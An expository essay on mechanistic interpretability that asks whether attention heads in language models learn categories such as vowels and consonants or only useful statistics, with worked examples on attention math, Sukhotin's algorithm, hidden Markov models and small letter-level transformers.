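# Whether attention in language models learns humanly meaningful features or only useful statistics

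## How attention works, and what it would take for it to mean something

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Most current ones are transformers, a kind of neural network that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer treats a text as a row of positions, and its attention mechanism carries information from earlier positions to the one where the model is about to make a prediction. For every position, the mechanism produces a set of weights that anyone can print, giving the share that each earlier position contributed. Some of these weights seem to follow grammar or meaning. Vaswani and colleagues remarked that many parts of their model's attention seemed related to the syntax and semantics of the sentences, and teachers often explain attention with stories in which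 one word or letter looks for another.

A story of this kind is central to AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's lecture *Let's build GPT* (2023), in which he codes a small transformer over nearly two hours and trains it on Shakespeare, letter by letter. About an hour in, he explains why a position should draw on some earlier letters more than others by speaking as a letter: "if I'm a vowel, then maybe I'm looking for consonants in my past". A few minutes later, he points to a row of eight uneven weights on the screen and extends the story. The eighth letter might be a vowel looking for consonants in the first four positions, he suggests, and one of the letters there might carry a signal that it is a consonant in that position, so the two would match.

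The weights on the screen had nothing to do with vowels. Karpathy mentions that he was feeding the attention code random numbers, so no letter stood at the eighth position or any other. He had also only just created the matrices that compute the weights, and a new matrix holds random values until training changes them, so the row was uneven by chance. He was right to say "maybe" and "could be", because his story illustrates what attention could learn and is not evidence of what any model has learned. Finding that out requires a trained model and a more exact version of the claim.

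### From letters to attention weights

A token is the unit of text that a model processes. In Karpathy's model, every character is a token, and his Shakespeare file of about a million characters contains 65 different ones, counting capitals and punctuation. Large models use words or parts of words as tokens. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and encodes Karpathy's sample greeting in only three.

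The model is trained to predict the next token. A stretch of nine letters provides eight exercises, in which the model predicts the second letter from the first, the third from the first two, and so on. After each batch of exercises, the training procedure shifts all the model's adjustable numbers slightly in the direction that makes the true next letters more probable. The training includes no labels for vowels and no instructions about where to attend.

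Inside the model each position holds a vector, a list of 32 numbers in Karpathy's case, which starts out as the sum of one vector for the letter and one for its place in the row. An attention head multiplies this vector by three matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. Karpathy glosses the query as what a position is looking for and the key as what it contains. To score position j from position i, the head takes the dot product of i's query and j's key (it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products), which comes out large when the vectors point the same way. The whole computation has three steps:

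sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

zᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

The top line gives the attention score, where d is the number of entries in each query and key vector. Longer vectors tend to produce larger dot products, and dividing by √d keeps the scores moderate. The middle line, the softmax, turns the scores into attention weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The bottom line mixes the values in those proportions to produce the head's output. Vaswani and colleagues write this for all positions at once as Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√dₖ)V. In a model that predicts the next token, a causal mask also sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which the exponential turns into a weight of zero. Without the mask, a position could use the letter it has to predict. A transformer layer runs several heads side by side, each with its own matrices. The original model had eight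 per layer.

Suppose training had produced the head from the story, and it is processing the final "o" in "hello". Each consonant's key scores 2 and each vowel's key scores 0, including the key of the "o" itself, since the "o" can attend to itself.

| | h | e | l | l | o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| exp(score) | 7.39 | 1 | 7.39 | 7.39 | 1 |
| Attention weight | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.04 |

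The exponentials add up to 24.17, and dividing each by that sum gives the bottom row. The model uses the information gathered this way at the "o" to predict the next character, perhaps a comma or a space. The earlier consonants help because they narrow down the word, and so what can come next.

The three consonants together receive about 92 percent of the attention. In a real model, that would be weak evidence that the head selects consonants. Three of the five letters are consonants, so a head that spread its attention evenly would give them 60 percent. A head that always attended to the previous letter would give them 100 percent, because that letter is an "l", even if its computation didn't distinguish vowels from consonants. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) studied very small transformers and found that a few heads in the one-layer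 models were mainly positional, including one that attended to either the current token or the previous one. Since English tends to alternate vowels and consonants, a positional head will look like a consonant-seeking head on most words.

### The score as a sum over pairs of features

What separates the two heads is the reason for the score, and the reason is open to inspection because the score has a simple form. Researchers often describe a model's internal vectors as sums of features, where a feature is a direction that is active when some property of the text is present. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a long review of attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks, treats this as a hypothesis with good support in a weak form (some concepts correspond to directions) and with counterexamples to the strong form (all of them do). If the vector at a position is a sum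 of features, then multiplying out the dot product gives a sum over pairs, with one feature from the query side and one from the key side:

sᵢⱼ = Σₘ Σₙ fₘ(i) fₙ(j) P(m, n) + remainder

Here fₘ(i) is the strength of feature m at position i, and P(m, n) is how strongly the head pairs feature m in a query with feature n in a key. The trained query and key matrices determine P(m, n). Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) call this way of splitting the score "QK attribution" and apply it to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

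Karpathy's story now becomes a claim about a few numbers. In the "hello" example, P(vowel, consonant) is 2 and P(vowel, vowel) is 0. The difference between them matters more than their size, because adding the same amount to every score at a position leaves the softmax unchanged. The claim also depends on the scores when the current token is a consonant. If P(consonant, consonant) exceeds P(consonant, vowel) by the same 2, the head prefers consonants whether or not the current token is a vowel. Kamath and colleagues found a similar effect in some heads, where part of the score came from a constant on the query side that made the heads generally favour names, whatever the current token was. The full claim is therefore that the preference for consonants is stronger at vowels than elsewhere, and that it comes from the two categories.

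The same sum can also describe the rival explanations. In a positional head, the large entries are for features that represent positions in the row. A head may also have learned separate entries for letter pairs, such as "o" with "l" or "e" with "t", with no category behind them. Leaving position aside, a one-layer letter model with 65 characters amounts to a 65-by-65 table of such entries. Counting only lower-case letters and treating "y" as a consonant, 105 of them pair a vowel with a consonant. Learning those 105 numbers separately can produce very similar attention patterns to learning a single vowel-consonant pairing, though the numbers arise differently. Short queries and keys somewhat favor the single pairing, because vectors of length 16, as in the lecture, give the head only 16 independent channels for filling the whole table.

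*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) examines how attention heads match items to a requested category in two mid-sized open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B. The researchers wrote lists that mixed fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries, ended each with a request for one category, and picked the three heads that attended most selectively to the requested items. For each category, they averaged the products of queries and keys over the items that matched the request, then subtracted the same average for items that did not match. The difference isolates the part of the interaction that depends on the match, and for each of the five categories it consisted of a single direction in the queries and a single direction in the keys. When the researchers swapped that part of the keys between two items, such as a fruit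 and an animal, attention moved from one to the other far more than when they swapped random parts of the same size. Some attention did not move, so the heads must also use information outside the five directions.

That is good evidence that trained heads can pair categories, at least for nouns in lists that experimenters wrote. The same subtraction would work for vowels and consonants. One weakness, which Lee and colleagues acknowledge, is that the researcher chooses the categories beforehand and the method finds the direction that best fits that choice. When they planted two known variables in a toy model, heads with spare capacity split each variable into smaller independent parts, and heads with too little capacity blended the two. The model's own units didn't match the planted variables in either case.

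A second network can propose the features instead. A sparse autoencoder learns to rewrite a model's vectors as sums of a few directions from a very large set, and people or other models then label each direction by the texts on which it is active. These labels can miss a feature's effect on attention. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, multiplied such directions by the next layer's query and key matrices and argue that a feature can change what a position attends to, or how much attention it attracts, without corresponding to any recognisable token. The remainder in the formula can also be large. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, when researchers replaced vectors inside GPT-4 with sums drawn from 16 million learned directions, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation. Even a complete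 explanation of one score does not explain how much attention a position receives, because the softmax compares that score with the others. Kamath and colleagues note that their method does not automatically show why the other positions scored lower.

### Where a head attends and what it passes on

The formula for the score contains queries and keys but no values. Elhage and colleagues emphasized this separation, calling the part of a head that determines where it attends the QK circuit and the part that determines what it passes on from there the OV circuit (O stands for an output matrix that writes the result back). The two can be studied separately. If a model is run once to record all its attention patterns, then run again with those patterns frozen, the second run no longer depends on queries and keys, and one can study what the heads move without studying how their sources were selected.

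This doubles the number of possible findings in the vowel example. A head might always attend to the previous letter and pass on that it is a consonant. Its attention pattern would then depend only on position, and only the OV circuit would represent the category. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) describes a comparable word feature that is active after an adjective. Position determines the attention score, while what the head passes on depends on meaning. A head could equally single out consonants but pass on only which letter it found, or almost nothing. Anyone who looks only at attention patterns will miss the category in the first head and may overestimate its importance in the second.

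The division also causes errors in a model's predictions. Suppose a head in a one-layer model attends from "in" back to "keep" and raises the probability of "mind", which helps with the phrase "keep in mind". If the same head also helps with "keep at bay", it attends from "at" to "keep" and raises the probability of "bay". But what it passes on from "keep" cannot depend on whether "in" or "at" was attending, so it must also make "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues frequently found such errors in the one-layer models they examined. English speakers would not group the phrases this way, and the errors follow directly from the head handling where to attend separately from what to pass on.

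### Probing, ablation, patching and steering

A probe, one of four tools that recur in research on these questions, is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as whether the current letter is a vowel, from a model's internal vectors or attention weights. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model learned the property. A flexible enough probe could tell vowels from consonants even in an untrained letter model, because each letter has its own vector and the probe can memorise which vectors belong to vowels. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes control tasks that a probe can solve only by memorising, which help researchers judge how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) concludes that probing cannot settle whether a model needs a property for its task, since the model may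 encode the property incidentally.

The other three tools intervene in the computation. Ablation removes a component's output. The survey *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes zero ablation, which replaces the output with zeros, from mean ablation, which replaces it with the component's average over many texts. Patching replaces a component's output with its output on another text. For example, a researcher could run a model on "the capital of France is" but replace one component's output with its output on "the capital of Italy is". If "Rome" becomes more likely relative to "Paris", that component carries something about the country. This test will not reveal the components that make the answer a city, since both texts share that. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that patching from a working text into a spoiled one tests whether the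 component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching in the opposite direction tests whether it is necessary. Steering strengthens or weakens a feature while the model runs. For instance, a researcher could add the "consonant" direction to the key of an "e" and see whether attention shifts towards that "e".

Interventions also have limits, because patching one attention head at a time generally cannot reveal whether that head would have the same effect if an earlier head had changed. This matters when researchers find, for example, that patching a head changes an answer's lead over its competitor by half a point, and then reuse that number to describe a whole mechanism. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) examine this problem in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* It was minor in the one connection they tested directly, between two groups of heads that help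 GPT-2 small pick the right name to finish a sentence. Changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by about 2.6 percent of its typical size in the median run.

Redundancy is a harder problem. Kamath and colleagues weakened a feature in the heads responsible for one behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but saw the effect only when they did so in roughly 3 to 10 percent of all heads. They suspect that later heads began to attend where they had not attended before. When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, weakening the feature in fewer than half as many heads was enough. If ablating a head has no visible effect, the head may therefore do nothing, or other heads may be able to take over its function.

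### Useful and meaningful at once

"The head has learned about vowels" and "the head has learned useful statistics" can both be true. Training rewards only prediction, so everything a head learns, including a vowel category, either helped to predict text or came along with something that did. If vowels resemble each other in what tends to precede and follow them, a model can learn one pattern for the group instead of a separate pattern for each vowel, and a model with limited capacity may well do so. People may have arrived at some of their categories for similar reasons.

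Small models can learn both humanly meaningful features and merely useful statistics from the same training objective. In models slightly larger than their main ones, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copied a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps with choosing pronouns and conjugating verbs. A grammarian would recognise those categories. They also saw heads that partly specialised in a quirk of tokenisation that readers never face. The name "Ralph" is a single token when a space precedes it, but at the start of a paragraph, where there is no space, it splits into "R" and "alph". At an "R", these heads attend back to an earlier " Ralph" and raise the probability of "alph".

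So a feature's usefulness doesn't settle whether people have the same concept. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that human and machine concepts overlap only in part, and that even apparent matches will usually differ on closer inspection. Their example is the "sentiment neuron", a single unit in an OpenAI model whose activity tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. They would prefer a new word for it, because "sentiment" suggests that the unit follows the human notion everywhere, including in cases nobody has checked. A letter model could likewise group all five vowels with "y" or the apostrophe, because those characters appear in similar contexts. "Vowel" would be a reasonable first label for that group, but it would need refining. Hewitt and colleagues also warn that researchers enjoy finding human-like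 things in networks, which is a reason to decide in advance what would count against such a finding.

### Five tests

The vowel head can serve as the model case. Suppose someone reports that a head in a trained model attends from vowels to consonants.

The report has to show that the pattern *beats a simple baseline*. One baseline is attention spread evenly across the letters. A tougher one is attention to the previous letter, which is best tested on words where the two explanations predict different things. From the "a" in "ocean", a positional head would attend to the "e" and a consonant-seeking head to the "c". Another baseline is an untrained copy of the same network, which is what Karpathy had on his screen. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for this baseline. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics seemed to show a dead fish responding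 to pictures of people. The paper reports similar false findings in neural networks. For example, a probe on a language model with entirely random weights did better than chance at telling positive film reviews from negative ones. The test also has to account for the number of heads, since GPT-2 small has 144 and about seven would pass the usual 5 percent threshold by luck. A head passes only if its preference for consonants is stronger than position, letter frequency, an untrained network or chance would produce.

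Beating the baselines doesn't show what the head responds to. The pattern *is computed from the category* if the scores come from pairing "vowel" with "consonant", which can be tested in the QK circuit. One direction should work for all the vowels, including some left out when estimating it, and replacing only the category part of a key should move attention, as it did for fruits and animals. If the scores consist of positional terms or unrelated entries for single letters, the head fails the test, however much of its attention goes to consonants. Partial passes are likely. A probe that can read "vowel" off the vectors isn't sufficient evidence, because the model may not compute with the information that a researcher can decode from it. When the category is in the OV circuit, the test applies there.

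The pattern *matters causally* if removing the vowel-consonant pairing changes the model's next-letter probabilities more than a random change of the same size would. Ablating the whole head is a poor test of this because it also removes everything else the head does. Steering the category within the queries or keys alone tests the claim more directly. A negative result is harder to establish than a positive one, because the researcher also has to rule out that other heads compensated for the change.

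A head that has passed the tests so far may have done so on a dozen well-chosen words. Its pattern *holds on ordinary text* if it also appears across a large, unselected sample and accounts for a good part of what the head does there. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* cites an experiment in which people interpreted a direction in BERT, an early language model from Google, and reached very different answers depending on which collection of texts the examples came from. Kamath and colleagues warn that their own labels name the role a head plays on the prompt under study and may not hold on a wider range of text. Many heads may be polysemantic, meaning that they do several unrelated jobs. If a head links vowels to consonants in some words and also matches brackets in program code, it is wrong to call it "the vowel head", although the narrower claim about those words can still be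 true.

The final question is whether the pattern *has a counterpart in people*. The shared word "attention" is no evidence that it does. Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, describes attention in living beings as the flexible control of limited computational resources and finds its relation to the machine version not always clear. A standard attention head does not conserve computation. It computes a score for every permitted pair of positions, and its weights add up to 1 only because the softmax normalises them. A counterpart can exist in the categories people use or in the way they process text. Readers of English certainly have the category "vowel", but only measurements of reading times, errors or brain activity could show that they also refer back to earlier consonants when they come to one. The proposed explanation of the head is a claim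 about that process, and finding the same process in people would be a discovery, whereas a shared category is easy to establish.

A head can fail this last test and pass the other four. It would then contain a category that is real, in use and stable across texts, but that people don't share. Hewitt and colleagues describe such a case from chess, where researchers extracted concepts from the program AlphaZero that human players didn't know, then taught them to four top grandmasters.

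## Vowels and consonants in small models trained on letters

Vowels are a useful first case because they are easy to find. Vowels and consonants alternate so regularly that counting which letters appear next to each other separates the two groups, without a neural network or attention. Anyone who reports a vowel category in a trained model has to compare it with the result of counting alone.

The best-known count is by the Russian mathematician Andrei Markov, who went through 20,000 letters of Alexander Pushkin's novel in verse *Eugene Onegin*. He wanted to show that averages can settle down over a long run of observations even when each observation depends on the one before. As Hayes recounts in *First Links in the Markov Chain* (2013), he presented his findings in an address on 23 January 1913. Reducing every letter to "vowel" or "consonant" gave him these proportions:

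| | Next letter is a vowel | Next letter is a consonant |
|---|---|---|
| After a vowel | 0.128 | 0.872 |
| After a consonant | 0.663 | 0.337 |

Vowels made up about 43 percent of the text, so if each letter were independent of the last, both rows would be 0.43 for vowels and 0.57 for consonants. Always guessing a consonant after a vowel and a vowel after a consonant would be right about 75 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for always guessing a consonant. The proportions are the same in reverse, so the letter before a vowel was also a consonant 87 percent of the time.

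### Sukhotin's algorithm

Markov knew which letters were vowels before he started. In 1962 the Soviet linguist Boris Sukhotin published a procedure that works it out from the text. It rests on the observation that letters of the same class rarely stand next to each other, as Sukhotin put it in *Optimization Algorithms of Deciphering as the Elements of a Linguistic Theory*, a later summary of his work. The best division of the alphabet into vowels V and consonants C is then the one with the most contacts between the two groups:

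Q = Σ f(v, c), summed over every v in V and every c in C

Here f(v, c) is the number of times the letters v and c are neighbours, in either order. Trying every possible division would take too long, so the algorithm uses a shortcut. It starts by treating all letters as consonants and totals each letter's contacts with other letters. The letter with the highest total becomes a vowel. The algorithm then subtracts two from each remaining letter's total for every contact with the new vowel, and repeats these last two steps until no total is above zero.

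The words "banana", "tomato" and "lemon" contain 14 contacts, four of them between "a" and "n". The algorithm needs three rounds:

| | a | o | n | m | t | e | b | l |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 7 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| "a" becomes a vowel | | 5 | −3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| "o" becomes a vowel | | | −5 | −2 | −3 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| "e" becomes a vowel | | | −5 | −4 | −3 | | −1 | −1 |

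At the start, "n" is as good a candidate for a vowel as "o". It drops out because all but one of its contacts are with "a", and two letters that are often adjacent probably belong to different classes. A letter's total is its contacts with supposed consonants minus its contacts with supposed vowels, so when "a" is reclassified as a vowel, each contact between "a" and "n" goes from plus one to minus one, lowering the total for "n" by two. That total is also the amount by which Q would rise if the letter became a vowel. *Sukhotin's Algorithm* (2010), a programmer's explanation of the method, accordingly describes it as a hill climb that continues as long as Q can increase.

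Adding the word "three" to the list makes the algorithm misclassify "h" as a vowel. The only neighbours of "h" are now "t" and "r", so its total is still 2 after "a", "o" and "e" have become vowels. (The double "e" doesn't count, since a letter can't be in a different class from itself.) The algorithm's own measure favours this answer, because all 17 contacts are between a vowel and a consonant when "h" is a vowel, compared with only 15 when it is a consonant. The mistake disappears with more text. If the list also includes "hat" and "hen", the total for "h" falls to zero and it stays a consonant.

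Longer texts produce the same kind of error. Thaine and Penn (2017), in *Vowel and Consonant Classification through Spectral Decomposition*, ran the algorithm on 26 writing systems, and it classified an average of 94.34 percent of letters correctly. Their figures for modern English imply that it found all five vowels but also classed two consonants as vowels. The Leipzig Corpora Collection's *Vowels and consonants according to Sukhotin's algorithm* (2021) lists what percentage of each letter's neighbors are consonants in a body of Albanian text, with 50 percent as the threshold for a vowel. The letter "h" reaches 61 percent and "g" 51. Albanian spells several single sounds with two letters, such as "sh" and "dh", so an "h" often follows a consonant. The collection's page for French (2024) shows a vowel classed as a consonant. The letter "œ" scores only 23 percent, probably because it so often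 stands before "u", as in "cœur".

A modified version does better on English. In *Suxotin's vowel identification algorithm*, Winstead (2024) added a step that reclassifies letters near the threshold, and he reports no errors on two English collections. On Italian, the worst of his seven languages, the algorithm missed four of 16 vowels and classified two consonants as vowels. He set the extra threshold by trying values on the same texts, so these scores probably overstate the method's accuracy.

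### Why neighbours reveal the class

Sukhotin's algorithm uses only the fact that vowels and consonants alternate. Letters of the same class can also fill the same gaps. Thaine and Penn list the frames in which each letter occurs, where a frame is the character before the letter and the character after it. In "the fat cat", the letter "a" occurs in the frames "f_t" and "c_t". They record which letters occur in which frames in a table of ones and zeros, then summarise the table by a few patterns using a standard technique called singular value decomposition. The strongest pattern mostly reflects how common a letter is. The second strongest assigns each letter a positive or negative number, and the sign separates vowels from consonants with 97.45 percent accuracy. Goldsmith and Xanthos had used a very similar method on transcribed speech sounds in 2009.

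Accuracy depends on the amount of context. When Thaine and Penn replaced the frames with pairs of adjacent letters, average accuracy fell to 89.06 percent. With the two preceding letters as context, it was 96.24 percent. A method that uses only preceding letters, as a next-letter model must, therefore loses little accuracy.

None of these methods can identify which of its groups contains the vowels. Thaine and Penn assume that the most frequent letter is a vowel, which was true of every writing system they examined except Vietnamese, where the most frequent letter is "n". The methods produce two groups even when a text has hardly any vowels. Hebrew and Arabic normally leave most vowels unwritten, and Thaine and Penn needed a separate test to recognise such scripts.

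Sukhotin claimed that procedures of this kind may serve as definitions of the things they find. A vowel would then be any member of the group that the algorithm picks out, and the "h" in "three" would have been a vowel until "hat" and "hen" were added. Thaine and Penn give the ordinary definition, which is based on how people produce sounds. Consonants involve an obstruction of the vocal tract, and vowels involve a stable stretch of resonance. A text contains no information about vocal tracts, but the two definitions agree on most letters because syllables tend to alternate between closing and opening the mouth. They differ where spelling does not follow sound.

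The Russian soft sign shows how unclear the boundary between vowels and consonants can be. It has no sound of its own and only modifies the consonant before it, but Sukhotin's method classed it as a vowel. According to Thaine and Penn, Sukhotin was rather pleased about this, because the letter had represented a vowel at an earlier stage of the language.

### Two hidden states

A hidden Markov model is closer to a language model because it learns by making a text more probable. It treats the text as the output of a machine that is in one of a few hidden states. Each state has its own probability of producing each letter, and after every letter the machine either stays in its state or switches. Training starts from nearly equal probabilities and adjusts them step by step. The researcher chooses the number of states but does not specify what any of them stands for.

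Chandak, Lee and Stamp (2021), in *A Comparison of Word2Vec, HMM2Vec, and PCA2Vec for Malware Classification*, include a demonstration on English before they turn to computer viruses. They took 50,000 characters from the Brown Corpus, a collection of American texts from 1961, and kept only lower-case letters and spaces. After 100 rounds of training, a model with two states had separated the vowels from the consonants:

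| | a | e | i | o | u | space | t | h | n | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.138 | 0.214 | 0.123 | 0.132 | 0.045 | 0.332 | 0.011 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| State 2 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.013 | 0.144 | 0.073 | 0.115 | 0.026 |

The model switched from state 1 to state 2 with probability 0.74 and back with probability 0.72, which is the alternation that Markov counted. It clearly grouped "h", which Sukhotin's algorithm misclassifies, with the consonants. It did the same with "y", even though "y" spells a vowel sound in words like "only".

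The space is the most common symbol in the vowel state. English words often begin and end with consonants, so spaces, like vowels, tend to have consonants around them. A more accurate name for the state would be "symbols that usually stand next to consonants". If a neural network learned the same group, someone who tested the network only on letters would call the group "vowels" and miss the space.

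The distinction between vowels and consonants also accounts for only a small part of the model's improvement in prediction. In the demonstration, training raised the average log-probability per character from −3.30 to −2.75. The probabilities in the full table imply that a model using only the frequency of each symbol would reach about −2.85, so roughly four-fifths of the improvement comes from letter frequencies and one-fifth from the two states. The number of states was also a choice. Chandak and colleagues mention earlier work by Cave and Neuwirth, who could interpret models with up to 12 states. English letters fall into many useful groups, and a model limited to two states separates vowels from consonants.

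### The Shakespeare model after "my most gr"

A transformer can exploit the alternation of vowels and consonants without attending to earlier letters. When it predicts what follows an "r", the "r" is the current letter, and its vector passes through the layers to the output whatever the attention heads add to it. That is enough to reproduce Markov's table. Attention helps when the prediction depends on letters further back, but the identity of an earlier letter is more useful than whether it was a vowel or a consonant, since the letter determines the class. A head that linked vowels to consonants would be useful mainly for saving capacity.

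Shyam Pather examined a trained version of the model from Karpathy's lecture. As Pather explains in *Beyond Self-Attention* (2024), it has about 10 million parameters in six blocks, and about an hour of training on Shakespeare was enough for it to produce passable imitations. Each block contains several attention heads followed by a feed-forward network, which processes the vector at each position separately. Given the prompt "my most gr", the model assigned these probabilities to the next character:

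| a | e | i | o | u | y | any other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.819 | 0.081 | 0.059 | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.000 |

The five vowels receive 99.9 percent of the probability. The model might have a vowel category, or it might have learned which letters follow particular strings. Its output would look the same either way, because a vowel almost always follows "gr" in English. The strong preference for "a" suggests something more specific than a vowel category or the letters that follow "gr", since "my most gracious" is a natural way to address a king.

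Pather's own explanation is statistical. He proposes that each block matches the prompt with a group of similar strings from the training text, and that its contribution to the prediction roughly reflects the letters that followed those strings. To test this, he recorded the output of the feed-forward network in every block for a ten-character prompt. He then compared these outputs with those for all 858,923 different ten-character strings in the Shakespeare file and kept the closest matches. For each block, he counted the letters that came after the matching strings in the file to get a distribution. A weighted sum of the six distributions approximated the model's prediction.

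For the prompt "And only l", the first block's output closely matched those for 94 strings, including "they l", "Henry l" and "gladly l". All of them end in "y", a space and "l". The letters that followed these strings come close to the model's prediction even without the other five blocks:

| | i | o | a | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.437 | 0.204 | 0.195 | 0.160 |
| Letters after the 94 strings | 0.389 | 0.250 | 0.222 | 0.139 |

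The prompt "hing tremb" shows why he needed the later blocks. The model predicted "l", as in "trembling", with near certainty, but the strings that the first block matched made "e" more likely. With all six blocks, the approximation gave "l" a probability of 0.997.

To measure the fit, Pather used the Hellinger distance between two probability distributions P and Q:

H(P, Q) = (1/√2) · √( Σᵢ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² )

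The distance between two distributions is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. A fair coin is about 0.11 from a coin that lands heads 65 percent of the time and about 0.18 from one that lands heads 75 percent of the time. Over 20,000 prompts, the average distance between the approximation and the model was 0.17. For comparison, Pather trained the same network three more times from different random starting points. The retrained copies predicted text about equally well and were, on average, about 0.11 from the original. The approximation is therefore not much further from the model than a retrained copy is, although on individual prompts its agreement with the model ranged from nearly perfect to almost none.

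The fit is impressive, but the comparison favours the approximation in two ways. Pather chose six similarity thresholds and six weights by trial and error. He also drew the prompts from the same file as the matching strings, so a prompt's own continuation could count towards its approximation. For example, the prompt "And only l" appears in its own list of matches.

He doubts that the approximation and the model compute the same result in different ways, though he acknowledges that they could. To test this, he found vectors that each make the model predict one particular letter with near certainty, and compared them with the output of the last feed-forward network. For the prompt "med me Aut", the output was closest in direction to the vectors for "o" and "h", the same letters that followed the matching strings. This is decent evidence that the feed-forward networks push the prediction towards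 those letters.

Pather's analysis does not establish what the attention heads do. A feed-forward network works on one position at a time, so it can recognise that a prompt ends in "y", a space and "l" only if the heads have already brought the earlier characters to the last position. Pather stresses that removing attention would change everything the feed-forward networks compute. But many different heads could supply the same information. One could attend to the character two places back whatever it is, and another could attend mainly to certain letters or a whole class of them. The strings in Pather's lists would match equally well in each case, and he compares the strings without examining the attention patterns of individual heads.

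### A bracket head that was an induction head

A small letter model trained on Nietzsche's writings provides a closer look at one head, and a warning about how quickly a plausible story can form around it. The person who trained it in 2026 was new to this kind of research and looked for heads that copy. The model had six blocks with four heads each. For every head, the OV circuit (the part that determines what a head passes on) can be written as a table showing how much attending to each character raises or lowers the score of every other character as the next one. A summary number then measures how far the head promotes whatever it attends to:

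copying score = Σₖ Re(λₖ) / Σₖ |λₖ|

The λₖ are the eigenvalues of the table, and Re(λₖ) is the real part of λₖ. A positive eigenvalue means attending to a certain mixture of characters makes that same mixture more likely. The score is 1 if all eigenvalues are positive and −1 if all are negative. The highest score for any head was 0.615, and the next highest was 0.35.

This head behaved like an induction head, which continues repeated sequences and needs no concept of quotation. In test sentences, it attended to whatever had followed an earlier occurrence of the current character. When the experimenter changed "cat" to "dog", its attention moved from the "a" to the "o". The head copied quotation marks more strongly than any other character, which suggested that it had learned the rule that an opening quotation mark needs a closing one. But a head following that rule should attend to quotation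 marks that are still open, and this head did not do so in the test sentences.

Brackets looked more promising, because attending to an opening bracket raised the score of a closing one and attending to a closing bracket lowered it, as a bracket rule would require. But the head attended to the most recent bracket, whether or not it still needed closing. In "A (B (C) D", only the first opening bracket is still open at the end, yet the head attended more to the second.

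The experimenter concluded that the OV circuit contained half of a bracket mechanism, but that it had no effect because the QK circuit (the part that determines where a head attends) could not locate the right bracket. This seems too pessimistic. When brackets are not nested, only the most recent one matters. If it is an opening bracket, a closing one must follow, and if it is a closing bracket, nothing is left to close. Most prose rarely nests brackets, so a head with these two circuits could give useful predictions in nearly all the places where Nietzsche uses brackets, and fail only where a person would have to keep count. The experimenter did not remove the head to see how the predictions changed, so it is unknown whether the head does this.

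The evidence is also thin because the prompts were few and handwritten, and the experimenter describes the controls as suggestive. Some of the controls did not fit the induction account either. In one sentence with a repetition, the head attended to an unrelated "r", and in two without a useful repetition, most of its attention fell on the first character. The controls were still enough to rule out the grammatical explanations as first stated. If the experimenter had stopped at the OV circuit, they would have reported a "quotation head" and had real measurements to support that label.

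### A direct test of vowel-to-consonant attention

Neither Pather nor the Nietzsche experimenter measured whether any head attends from vowels to consonants. The experiment would be quick, since a model this size trains in about an hour, but the obvious method gives the wrong answer.

That obvious way is to compare how much attention consonants receive from vowels and from other consonants. Consider a head that ignores letters altogether and always gives 80 percent of its attention to the previous letter and 20 percent to the one before that. Under Markov's proportions, the letter just before a vowel is a consonant 87 percent of the time and the letter two places before it 41 percent of the time. When the current letter is a consonant, the figures are 34 and 69 percent. The head's average attention to consonants would therefore be:

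- from a vowel: 0.8 × 0.87 + 0.2 × 0.41 = 0.78
- from a consonant: 0.8 × 0.34 + 0.2 × 0.69 = 0.41

This head's attention depends only on position. Because vowels and consonants tend to alternate, it would still appear to attend to consonants when the current letter is a vowel and to vowels when it is a consonant, as Karpathy's explanation predicts. In an English model, spaces would change the exact numbers but not remove the effect.

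A fair test has to remove the effect of distance. On text that the model has not seen in training, the researcher first works out how much attention each head gives on average to the letter one place back, two places back and so on, separately for each current letter. Call this average b(d) for distance d. Then, at each vowel, the excess attention to consonants is

excess = Σⱼ (aᵢⱼ − b(i − j)) cⱼ

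where aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from position i to position j, and cⱼ is 1 if the letter at j is a consonant and 0 otherwise. For a purely positional head, the excess is zero at every vowel. Words like "ocean", untrained copies of the network and a correction for the number of heads are as important here as in the general baseline test. The researcher would also need to repeat the analysis on several trained copies, since Pather's retrained copies did not make identical predictions.

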